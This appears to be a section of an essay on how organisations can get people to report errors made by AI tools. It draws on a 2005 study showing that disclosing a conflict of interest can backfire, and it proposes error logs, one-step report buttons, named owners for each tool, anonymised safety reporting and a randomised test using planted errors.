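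People may also blame the overseer too much. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with AI can make others see that employee as the main person responsible, even when this is unfair. It recommends safe channels for reporting near misses with AI. Both tendencies discourage overseers from reporting errors, either because they blame the AI and see no reason to report or because they expect colleagues to blame them.

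### Whether disclosure gives people permission to do worse

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in 2005 that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the other person's estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who kept it hidden. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not by enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure. One explanation is that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

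Only part of this carries over to an AI system that admits it can be wrong. The advisers had a motive to mislead, whereas the AI system is admitting that it is unreliable. There is also no good reason to think that a model feels licensed to do worse after a warning, as a person might. But the people around the model might feel that way. A company might release a tool with less testing because the notice tells users to check, and an employee might put "drafted with AI, may contain errors" at the top of a memo instead of checking it. The coin experiment makes both plausible, though it did not test them.

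The behaviour of the people receiving advice applies more directly to AI. They discounted a disclosed bias too little, much as some people still followed an AI after learning that it was usually wrong. A warning to the user is therefore not a good reason to close an incident report. The warning may protect the organisation from liability, but it does not stop the error from happening again.

### From an admission to a repair

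A workable way to report errors would be to have software record them and leave people the judgments that software can't make. Suppose a tool like Annie tells a reviewer that it has listed a diagnosis that isn't in the hospital's letter. Ordinary software should save that message with the output, the source document, the tool's version, the time and the reviewer's changes. Nobody then has to reconstruct the error later, and the log keeps examples that a busy reviewer would have corrected and forgotten.

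The log can't replace reports by people. It leaves out errors the system doesn't recognise and includes cases where the system admitted an error it hadn't made. Each entry should count as unconfirmed until a person has checked it. The reviewer must also know the log's limits, because someone who believes the software has already reported an error to the right people will not report it again.

Reviewers should be able to report an error in one step. Every output, including the AI's admissions, could have a button beside it labeled "This was wrong: send it to the owner". The software would already have filled in the details, and a comment would be optional. The form should also ask whether the error reached a patient or customer, because that determines how quickly someone has to act. The button must be just as easy to find when the AI has admitted nothing, or the reports will only repeat what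 is already in the log.

Each report then needs to go to a named person who can change the tool, suspend it or require the vendor to repair it. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles similarly advises making sure that "every agent is owned by a person". In 2026, the standards body BSI found limited evidence that organisations consistently have clear owners for AI. The owner should have a deputy and a deadline, and should report product faults to the developer instead of leaving each customer to discover them.

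Aviation's example suggests keeping the owner separate from anyone who can punish the reporter. In a large organisation, a safety team could receive the reports, contact the reporter if necessary and remove the reporter's name before the owner sees the case. A small clinic can't hide who was on duty, so it has to rely on a written promise about discipline and on managers who keep it. In either case, managers should not use the log to rank reviewers by how many of the AI's admitted errors they let through, because reviewers would soon learn to avoid confirming those errors.

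Finally, an automatic receipt is a start, but the owner should also tell the reporter what they found and did. For example, they might write, "The tool confused the family history with the patient's own diagnoses. We have turned off that feature and are checking 212 earlier summaries." If the owner decides to do nothing, they should tell the reporter why. A short monthly list of faults and repairs would let colleagues who never file reports see that reporting has an effect.

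An organisation can test this reporting route before relying on it. It could randomly assign reviewers to three versions of a tool, all with the same planted errors. The first would not mention the errors, the second would admit and correct them, and the third would also show the report button next to each admission. The main result would be the share of caught errors that reviewers report, not the total number of reports. The test should also include errors that the tool never admits, to find out whether reviewers who get used to confirming its admissions stop reporting anything else.
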